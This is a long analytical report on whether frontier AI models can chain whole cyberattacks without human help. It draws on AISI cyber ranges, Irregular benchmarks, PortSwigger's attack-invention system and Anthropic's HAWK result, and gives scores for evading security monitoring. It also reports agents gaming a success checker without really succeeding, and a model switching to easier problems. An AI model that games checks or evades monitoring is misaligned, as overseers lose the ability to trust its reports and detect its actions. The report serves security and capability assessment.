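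The percentages are hard to compare between modes. On the second attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 50% of its tasks autonomously and 60% with the expert's plan, but the tasks were different. In the autonomous and self-scaffolded modes, the same model set the tasks, attempted them and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts by hand only for the runs with the expert's plan. DeepSeek did poorly partly because of errors at the company hosting the model.

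Besides the order of the tasks, the expert's plan included what was worth looking for on the network. The autonomous agent had to find this out for itself, so part of the improvement came from information about the target that a real attacker's expert adviser might not have.

A fixed plan can also hinder a model. On the first attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed three of nine tasks with the expert's plan and five of nine with its own list. Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own list, failed only one of 20 tasks, which was to obtain the administrator's login details. The expert's route depended on those details, but the model found another way to the file. This shows that at least one model of late 2025 could sometimes work out its own chain of steps, which requires an expert according to the chaining argument.

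### Single skills and long scenarios at Irregular

Irregular tests many of OpenAI's models on both single skills and long scenarios, so readers can track both over time. The single-skill tests cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion (avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools). The scenarios come from CyScenarioBench, the benchmark Irregular relied on when it first made the argument.

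Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex is the clearest evidence for the argument. The model averaged about 80% on network attacks and on vulnerabilities, yet solved none of the long scenarios. Irregular calls this a "composition gap" and attributes it to unreliable sequencing and adaptation, not to missing techniques. But by the compounding formula, even a model that planned perfectly would complete a ten-step attack only 11% of the time if it succeeded at each step 80% of the time.

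The gap then narrowed from one model to the next in Irregular's tests. In *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model completed some scenarios but did worse when it had to stay coherent over a long sequence or make quick decisions. GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios at a lower cost per success, according to *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular named operational security, which includes staying hidden, as an example of what still limited GPT-5.5 in the real world. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records at least one success on 7 of 11 scenarios. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores differ slightly from those in its first test.

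| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | none solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first test | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's average on the scenarios was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it solved 9 of the 10 at least once. Much better chaining could explain this, but so could small improvements in the steps. If each scenario needed three or four network steps and the same number of exploits, at the success rates in the table, raising those rates from 94% and 85% to 100% would roughly double the share of scenarios completed, even if chaining had not improved.

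GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of its attempts at the scenarios, despite perfect scores on two of the three skills. Difficulty with chaining or with evasion could explain this equally well. If every scenario required the model to evade detection just once, with a 52% chance of success, it would complete at most 52% of them, which is less than the 59% it achieved. Some scenarios presumably require no evasion and others require a lot, and Irregular's published averages do not separate the two explanations.

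The scenarios also require skills that the single-skill tests leave out. Irregular says some require the model to find login details in a recorded meeting, and others require it to deceive simulated employees, some warier than others. Irregular therefore scores reconnaissance, social engineering, operational security and planning separately in the scenarios, reasoning that each can improve independently. A model could have a perfect record on networks and software flaws and still fail a scenario because an employee did not believe it. Irregular also acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are coarse. Its results show that long scenarios are harder than single tasks, but not how much of the extra difficulty comes from chaining.

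### Which steps are solved?

GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores on network attacks and vulnerabilities suggest that the strongest models now do many well-defined steps reliably. In Irregular's hardest single-skill tests, models' scores stayed close to zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. At that time, Irregular still listed both gaps in single skills and poor coordination as reasons why models could not carry out intrusions alone.

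Models have improved just as fast at reverse engineering. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's results on a benchmark of this skill, where the model solved 88% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The weakness that Liu and colleagues found at the start of the year is therefore largely gone in the best model, at least on tasks of this kind. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that apply to the public version.

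Before GPT-6 Astra, models were still unreliable on the hardest steps. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half. An expert working with any of these models would have had to deal with failed steps as well as bad plans.

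Attacking real products remains much harder for models than solving prepared exercises. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives a model current software or hardware and a security objective, with no planted flaw and no hint about where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the hardest band. Some challenges may require several linked steps, so some failures may come from chaining rather than from a missing skill. But GPT-6 Astra solved every vulnerability exercise in Irregular's single-skill suite, so how well a model appears to handle individual steps depends heavily on whether they come from prepared exercises or real products.

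Irregular and OpenAI describe the limit slightly differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Evasion is the clearest exception to the claim that models can do the steps. Every model in the table scored between 49% and 56% on evasion, while scores on the other skills ranged from about 80% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single-skill challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two groups, the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges. A better plan can reduce how often an agent risks detection, but the agent still has to get past the monitoring at some point.

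This weakness is easy to miss in tests of long attacks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alert. A model can complete a whole range without hiding, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether it could do the same in a network that someone is watching.

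## How far do models now chain attacks without human help?

Before April 2026, no model had completed a whole attack on any of AISI's cyber ranges. By December, two models had broken into its hardest range in every run they finished. The table's last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the span of true success rates that could have produced each result. The intervals are wide because each model had only about ten attempts.

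| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
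| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

### Two ranges with a planted route

The company network in The Last Ones is small and weakly defended. The agent starts with access to it and must complete 32 steps, across several machines and network segments, to take full control. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. There is certain to be a way through, because AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

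In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only about 2 more than Opus 4.6. Most of its lead came from the three complete runs. The middle of the attack may contain a few hard steps, and a model that gets past them may usually finish. But the averages don't show where each run stopped, so the failures may instead have been spread throughout the attack.

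AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) completed 6 of 10 attempts. By the compounding formula, a model needs a success rate of 96.3% per step, counting any retries, to complete 30% of 32-step attacks, and 98.4% to complete 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Each checkpoint had only ten runs, so some of the difference could also be luck.

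The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system and includes both ordinary IT systems and industrial ones. In April, Mythos Preview never completed this range because it got stuck in the IT part. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could evidently do the industrial steps at least some of the time.

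### What a larger token budget buys

The more tokens agents spent on The Last Ones, the more steps they completed, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a budget above the limit of 100 million. In a separate post on token budgets, AISI found a rough rule for its cyber tests, in which each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

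Here b is the gain from one doubling, and a sets the starting level. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 5 percentage points. Increasing the budget from 10 million tokens to 20 million then adds 5 points, and so does increasing it from 50 million to 100 million, though the second increase takes five times as many extra tokens. The rule must eventually break down, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

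Some models make much better use of a large token budget than others. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's chart of The Last Ones, where older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the curves for the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. The scaffold may explain part of this difference, and AISI could not measure how much it and the model each contribute. But AISI's comparison of models with the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

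An agent with tokens to spare can return to a lead it dropped or try a second approach after the first one fails. Under the chaining argument, an expert would supply some of that persistence. Evaluators who compared an expert-steered run with an autonomous run on a small token budget would therefore credit the expert with some gains that more tokens could have produced. This matters most for recent models. When a model's performance has levelled off, extra tokens help little, so an expert who knows why it is stuck has more to offer.

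### Time horizons and the end of the task suite

Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons, but only for cyber tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its May post. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend.

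At that point AISI's tasks became too easy to measure the best models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on all six once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Its earlier estimates were also uncertain, because AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

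AISI bases these time horizon estimates on its narrow tasks, so a long horizon does not by itself show that a model can chain an attack across a network. But the six longest tasks allow a rough comparison with The Last Ones. If the failure rate per hour of human work were constant, a model that completed 60% of 20-hour attacks would complete between 74% and 82% of tasks lasting 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six. Something besides length must have made The Last Ones harder, and the need to link steps across machines is an obvious possible cause.

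That weakly supports the claim that the strongest models of spring 2026 failed mainly at chaining. There are only six long tasks, the human times are partly guesses, and the range may also require skills that the narrow tasks leave out. Another comparison also suggests that chaining was the main problem. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, yet it completed The Last Ones half as often as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. But with only 3 and 6 successes, the two models could easily be equally good at it.

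### Zero Energy

A planted route makes chaining easier because the range's designer has already worked out a sequence of steps that leads to the goal, and the agent only has to find it. In a real network, the attacker has to discover whether any such sequence exists. AISI built its next major test, Zero Energy, to see whether models could do this. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had gone through threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack it) and an expert review of its security design, and that had no intentional way in.

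The company is fictional and does sensitive commercial research. AISI built its network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network separates corporate, management and research systems, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. The agent received only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

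AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the computing infrastructure cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never reached it.

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used fewer tokens than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so its success on a much harder network did not depend on a much larger token budget. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

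Thesis9 rightly objects to press coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. That compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long a human attacker would have taken. The five months do show how fast models were improving, because AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but some models succeeded the first time it was used for testing.

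The two successful models treated the network as a research problem, an approach AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. When a known technique did not work against a well-protected service, they formed hypotheses about how the service behaved and designed experiments to test them. They also built or repaired tools and combined what they had learned on different systems. Zorz adds that this work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography.

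Combining findings from different systems is chaining in the strict sense, because the agent uses the result of one step to make another possible without being told the order. Testing a hypothesis about one service helps it get through a single hard step. Success on Zero Energy seems to have required both abilities, so it is strong evidence that these models can carry out a whole attack but weak evidence about which ability had improved more.

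### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

The most important flaw in the test was a configuration error that let the agents reach internal systems from the beginning, though they still had no login details. AISI had intended them to start outside the protected part of the network. Because they could skip breaking in, the attack was shorter than AISI had designed, though it is not clear by how much. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. According to Thesis9, the next version will test an agent that starts outside separately from one that already has a foothold.

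The network's automated protection was running during the attack, but no person or AI system monitored the alerts or responded to them. The agents could therefore experiment for many hours without a defender shutting them out. On a monitored network, some of those experiments might have exposed them, and models still scored only about 50% for evading detection in Irregular's tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable, although detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

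The network was also smaller than a typical company's, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. That gave the agents less to explore but also fewer ways in, so it is hard to say whether it made the attack easier. Two other differences probably did make it easier. Zorz notes that AISI had switched off one of Windows' own protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The objective was also narrow. An agent succeeded once it had administrative control of the research systems, and it did not have to keep its access, steal anything or cause damage.

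AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The result is still a valid measure of what the models can do, but an ordinary user might not get the same work out of them. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability.

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were also on Zero Energy, the only hardened network AISI tried. The confidence interval in the table, 74% to 100%, applies to repeated runs on that network and doesn't estimate how often the model would succeed on others. Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task, so one run on each of twelve networks would be much more informative. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy.

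The result is consistent with Irregular's report that it had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, but it had the weaknesses just described, and some of Irregular's targets may be harder. The NCSC warned that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended security standards.

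### Is chaining still what stops them?

On small networks with no active defenders, the strongest models now chain whole attacks by themselves. The second premise of the chaining argument is that models fail at whole attacks mainly because they chain badly. It explains little on these networks, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did not fail. Expert help could not have produced many more complete attacks either. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 74%, the bottom of its interval, perfect help would multiply it by less than 1.4.

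An expert might still make the attack faster or cheaper. Zorz reports that AISI listed human steering of the agent, better scaffolds and larger budgets as things that could improve the results. But AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and on a range that a model always completes, human help could improve only speed and cost.

GPT-6 Astra still fails many attempts at Irregular's long scenarios, but poor evasion would explain those failures as well as poor chaining would. GPT-5.6 Sol was not far behind GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's single-skill tests of network attacks and vulnerabilities, yet it never succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra always did. The two models may differ mainly in chaining, but if the only ways through Zero Energy required original research, a single discovery beyond GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would have been enough to stop it every time.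 This second explanation is plausible because GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests on real products, which have no planted flaws.

A better plan would not have got GPT-5.6 Sol past such an obstacle, but an expert who could make the discovery would have. According to Thesis9, AISI also cautions that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testing the model with an expert's plan, or with the hardest step already done, would help separate these explanations, but AISI has not reported such a test.

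For weaker models, the second premise remains plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 got through half of The Last Ones on average but never finished it, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but stalled at step 11. Attackers can run open-weight models without a developer's safeguards or monitoring, so these models matter more to the real threat than their scores suggest. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC therefore expects open models to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

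## What do experts contribute when they work with these models?

The chaining argument also assumes that experts can supply the missing links cheaply. Whether they can depends on what experts actually do when they work with a model. They can contribute in at least five ways:

- choosing the target or the question
- planning the order of work
- supplying knowledge that the model lacks
- noticing dead ends
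- checking that a result is real

Of the things experts contribute, only planning and noticing dead ends count as chaining the steps of an attack. An expert can also make a model far more useful without linking any steps, by picking a promising target or throwing out false results.

Accounts of three projects from the summer of 2026 give enough detail to separate these jobs. Kettle's *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents attacks on websites. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a model weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff searched their own cloud platform for weaknesses. All three projects succeeded, and the people involved wrote the accounts. None is a controlled comparison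 of people with and without AI, so they are better evidence of who did each job than of how much each job mattered.

| Contribution | HTTP Terminator | HAWK | Cloud platform, automated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Kettle | Anthropic's staff | AISI's staff |
| Planning the work | Kettle, in the system's design | Mostly the model | The model |
| Supplying knowledge | Technical specifications and Kettle | Published papers, which the model read | The model |
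| Noticing dead ends | Mostly ordinary code | The model | The model |
| Checking results | Ordinary code, then Kettle | The model's test program, then HAWK's designers | AISI's engineers |

### A system for inventing attacks

Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which sells software for testing the security of websites and has a commercial interest in the conclusions. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, announces the research on PortSwigger's site and also promotes Burp AT, a product that combines AI with the company's tools for professional testers.

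The research concerned desync attacks, which Kettle had studied for four years. Many websites have an outer server that passes visitors' requests to an inner one over a shared connection. An attacker who can make the two servers place the end of a request at different points can interfere with other people's requests. Kettle chose this subject because he could tell whether a technique was new.

He divided his research method into four stages: inventing ideas (ideation), testing them (evaluation), turning the ones that work into proven attacks (weaponization) and using each discovery to find the next (cascade). He considered whether a model, ordinary code or a person should do each task. He recommends starting with a model and gradually moving work to code, which is more accurate and easier to improve.

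The system split 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, and a model proposed a few attacks for each fragment, producing 30,000 distinct ideas. Ordinary code then tried them on about 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised security testing, and found roughly 700 vulnerable targets. The most productive idea, which exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank, came from a line in a specification that Kettle would never have paid much attention to. The exact attack the model proposed did not work on any site, but a simpler version did.

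AI agents did the weaponization, but badly at first. Kettle calls their understanding of desync attacks "terrible". Like untrained beginners, they mistook normal server behaviour for a vulnerability, and better instructions did not help. He changed their tools to rule out some of these mistakes and wrote fixed code to judge whether an attack had worked. The agents then found ways to pass the check without succeeding. Once he had blocked those, the system produced no false positives. He also started each step with an empty context and passed on only evidence and scripts, to keep bad reasoning in one step from causing more errors later in a long run. An expert has to build this safeguard into the software only once.

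After that, the system could invent, test and prove attacks without Kettle. It also helped improve its own methods. When he wanted to make one type of attack more reliable, an agent proposed sixteen ways, and agents and code tested each one on every target. One survived testing, and it was extremely effective on targets with a suitable kind of inner server.

### When more context makes a model less inventive

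Kettle also tested whether models could reinvent an unpublished technique of his for detecting whether an outer server alters incoming traffic. When he just asked how to do this, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time never came up with it. When he narrowed the question to a concrete sub-problem and ruled out one obvious answer of little value, they succeeded 5% of the time. When he also gave them the older trick that had inspired his technique, the success rate fell back to 0%. The models focused on the trick's use of timing and missed the general principle behind it. This is why he later fed the system such short fragments.

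An expert's knowledge can therefore make a model less inventive, much as an expert's plan seemed to hold back Gemini 3 Pro in the experiment by Mamun and colleagues. The narrower question did help, but choosing it took judgement about which part of the problem was promising. The harm from extra context may also be temporary. When Kettle repeated the test shortly before publication, the same hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 30%. Kettle tested only one technique and reports percentages without the number of attempts, so the figures are only a rough guide.

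### Where Kettle stepped back in

At the cascade stage, Kettle still did much of the thinking. One discovery began when a software bug garbled one of the system's ideas, and the garbled version happened to expose a memory leak on an investment website. He realised that the system was triggering many kinds of dangerous behaviour but ignoring everything except desync attacks. He had it flag other odd responses, studied them, and widened the search again, which eventually led to a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used server program. At every step, he analysed a finding and oversaw a change to the code.

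Kettle then tried to automate this too. The system gave a model the evidence for each finding and prompted it for possible explanations and implications. The model made small connections but had trouble making broader ones that he could see. Telling it "You're not thinking big enough" helped a little. Most of its suggestions were minor, but an important one was that some servers use the same code to read requests and responses, so an attacker may be able to reach features meant only for responses. The model made this connection only some of the time. Kettle recognised that the idea applied far beyond desync attacks, saw that it explained odd behaviour he had met before, and searched for earlier work on it. He named it Shared-Parser Confusion and regards it as one of the project's most significant discoveries. He thinks neither he nor the system would have found it alone.

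PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) concludes that the system is most powerful with a researcher at "exactly one point", the cascade. That describes how Kettle steered the finished system, but leaves out the work he put into building it. He also chose the subject, designed the tests and dealt with the agents' false successes. A bug in his test code hid working attacks for months, and he found it only after two collaborators used one of the system's ideas to break into a server that the system had missed.

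The cascade is loosely a form of chaining, because each finding builds on the last. But Kettle linked research ideas, while agents and code linked the steps of each attack. The model failed to identify which odd result mattered, which is a different problem from losing track of a plan. If that also counts as chaining, the argument is little more than a claim that experts have better ideas.

### HAWK

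Like a long network intrusion, a long investigation in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in ciphers and signature schemes, requires someone to connect results and abandon bad approaches. It can therefore show whether a model needs an expert to do those things. Unlike in an intrusion, there is no defender to alert, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result, because making it safe again would have made it uncompetitive.

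The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK. According to Anthropic, the researcher only helped with project management, such as advising on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking. Several AI agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another agent, rather than the researcher, found a way to make it work.

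Checking the attack was also fairly easy. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) demonstrated it on a small version of HAWK, recovering a working key in a few hours on one server. Anyone can then test whether the key produces valid signatures.

Experts had nevertheless done much of the work in advance. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, and the model found one (The Hacker News, 2026). In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent describes the missing step as modest. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, and that a person reached similar results later that week. That person may have been helped by knowing that an attack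 existed. The step was also harder than it looks in hindsight, since several researchers had come close without finding it. But if Ducas is right, human experts did supply the direction, through published papers that any attacker's model can read without an expert present.

Anthropic's other main result shows a different kind of human help. A second researcher had Mythos Preview look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model kept responding that this was impossible, and later it searched for easy results and tried to switch to another cipher. In the three days before the model's main discovery, the researcher sent it three substantive messages, all telling it to keep looking for something difficult and new. Overruling the model when it wrongly gives up on a path is chaining, but here it took little effort and required persistence rather than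 expertise. Most of the human effort went into checking. The model found the improved attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### AISI's own cloud platform

The cloud test is closer to a real intrusion. AISI's staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform that held no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or login details.

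The study used three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, automated probing, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, human-guided testing, a security researcher approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand while the model kept searching.

Automated probing and human-guided testing both found the misconfiguration behind the most serious attack, in which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. Exploiting the misconfiguration required five independent steps. AISI's engineers thought the route was understandable but unintuitive, and that a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens. Because automated probing also found the misconfiguration, the expert's guidance was not necessary for the main discovery. It may have made the search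 faster, but AISI gives no times for the two methods.

An expert also has less to add to a five-step attack than to a longer one. By the compounding formula, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes a five-step chain 59% of the time. An expert who fixes 80% of its failed steps raises the completion rate to 90%, about 1.5 times as high. On a 32-step attack, the same expert makes success 15 times as likely.

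Experts were most needed to check the model's findings. Source-code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these flaws were less serious than the model reported or impossible to exploit. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and in others the model had missed protections elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time. An outside attacker would lack that knowledge but could check a flaw by trying to exploit it, at some risk of detection. One of AISI's two monitoring systems raised no alerts about the autonomous agent, while the more advanced one flagged some of its aggressive behaviour.

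### How cheap is an expert's planning?

Other researchers do much of the planning themselves. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, doubts accounts in which a model does advanced research from a single prompt. To test an earlier proposed attack on HAWK, he used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and wrote perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. He broke the work into small steps and checked each one, and the experiments showed that one of the attack's assumptions did not hold. Three hundred prompts would average about one every ten minutes, day and night, which leaves an expert little time for anything else. He presumably spent far less on computing than Anthropic did, though, so some of his effort may have replaced tokens.

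The best evidence that planning can take experts little time comes from the security firm Calif, which used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to extend an existing break-in to a WordPress website. Calif's team built the chain in under an hour, and its *The WordPress Chain Massacre* estimates that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks. According to PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), the team still had to do the work of chaining, which meant knowing what should be possible next and pointing the model towards it. But the comparison rests on Calif's own estimate of how long the work would take without AI.

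In the break-in that Calif started from, however, the model probably did much of the linking, or at least made it much faster, if Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber is right. Tenable quotes Kues as writing that no researcher could have found and completed that attack in 10 hours without AI. According to Securonix, Kues also doubted that an expert who already had the first flaw could have turned it into a full attack in that time.

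Experts can also plan once and reuse the result. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how nine British government organisations used AI to search their public code in the spring of 2026. In a month, they recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, though some of the weaknesses were already known. The best findings depended heavily on people to break the problem down and understand the wider context, but the teams put much of that planning into software. One department turned a large audit into reusable instructions, and another team had AI agents combine separate weaknesses into possible attack paths.

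Once an expert's plan is built into the scaffold, everyone who uses the software later can reuse it with little effort. Kettle has also released the HTTP Terminator for others to adapt. However, building in the plan raises the agent's autonomous score, which narrows the gap between that score and what an expert can achieve. A less skilled attacker may benefit from the plan too.

### Is judgement what experts now add?

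In several of these projects, the expert's most distinctive contribution was judging what was worth trying. Hughes describes Kettle's part as recognising which unusual results to pursue. Researchers at the security firm elttam had a similar experience when looking for flaws in a program called Flowise. PentesterLab reports that models were much more useful for exploring variations once a person had found an interesting direction than for finding subtle flaws on their own. This judgement overlaps with chaining when an expert decides whether to abandon a path, but it also includes choosing the problem and recognising an important result, neither of which is part of a plan for a single attack.

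The cloud test is evidence that models don't always need a person to choose their leads, because the model found an unintuitive route without one. Its goal was clear, though, and it could check whether it had reached data it was not allowed to see. Kettle's model had no similar way to check whether an idea was important. Expert judgement may therefore matter most when nobody can define success in advance. This is more common in research into new attacks than in breaking into a given network, where the aim is usually obvious.

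Standard tests miss part of this contribution. A cyber range gives the agent a target and an objective, so it doesn't test how well an expert chooses targets. If experts now help most with that choice, comparing autonomous and expert-steered runs on the same range would underestimate their value, even if it measured chaining perfectly.

Some discoveries do not require an expert's judgement. In November 2026, Otto (2026) described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he or she found a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, needed six hours and two free AI models. One success does not show how often beginners would succeed, and finding a flaw is much less than carrying out a whole attack. But there are so many plugins to search that a beginner can sometimes find a serious flaw without knowing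 which leads an expert would follow.

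## What happened when people and AI were tested together?

If the chaining argument is right, an expert and a model together should do far better than either alone. The individual research collaborations could not test this. A randomised trial, three competitions and a contest on a working university network each tested part of it, but most participants were not experts.

### A randomised trial without experts

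*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people, some novices and some with a technical background, and gave half of them access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three of the tests were complete attack chains.

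AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished. The estimated uplift was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but 157 people are too few to measure such differences well. If participants were split evenly by skill level and AI access, each of the four groups had about 39 people, and an 18-point difference could have a margin of error of about 22 points. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain.

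Counting completed attacks can also hide a real improvement. In an invented example, AI raises a person's success rate from 50% to 70% on each of ten steps. The chance of finishing all ten rises 29-fold, from 0.1% to 2.8%. Among 78 people, that means about two completed attacks instead of none, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss.

Within each chain, novices gained most on the first questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than a boost on every task. This fits the idea that a novice with a model can start an attack but not link the steps to the end, but it fits equally well with the later questions being too hard for the models of 2025.

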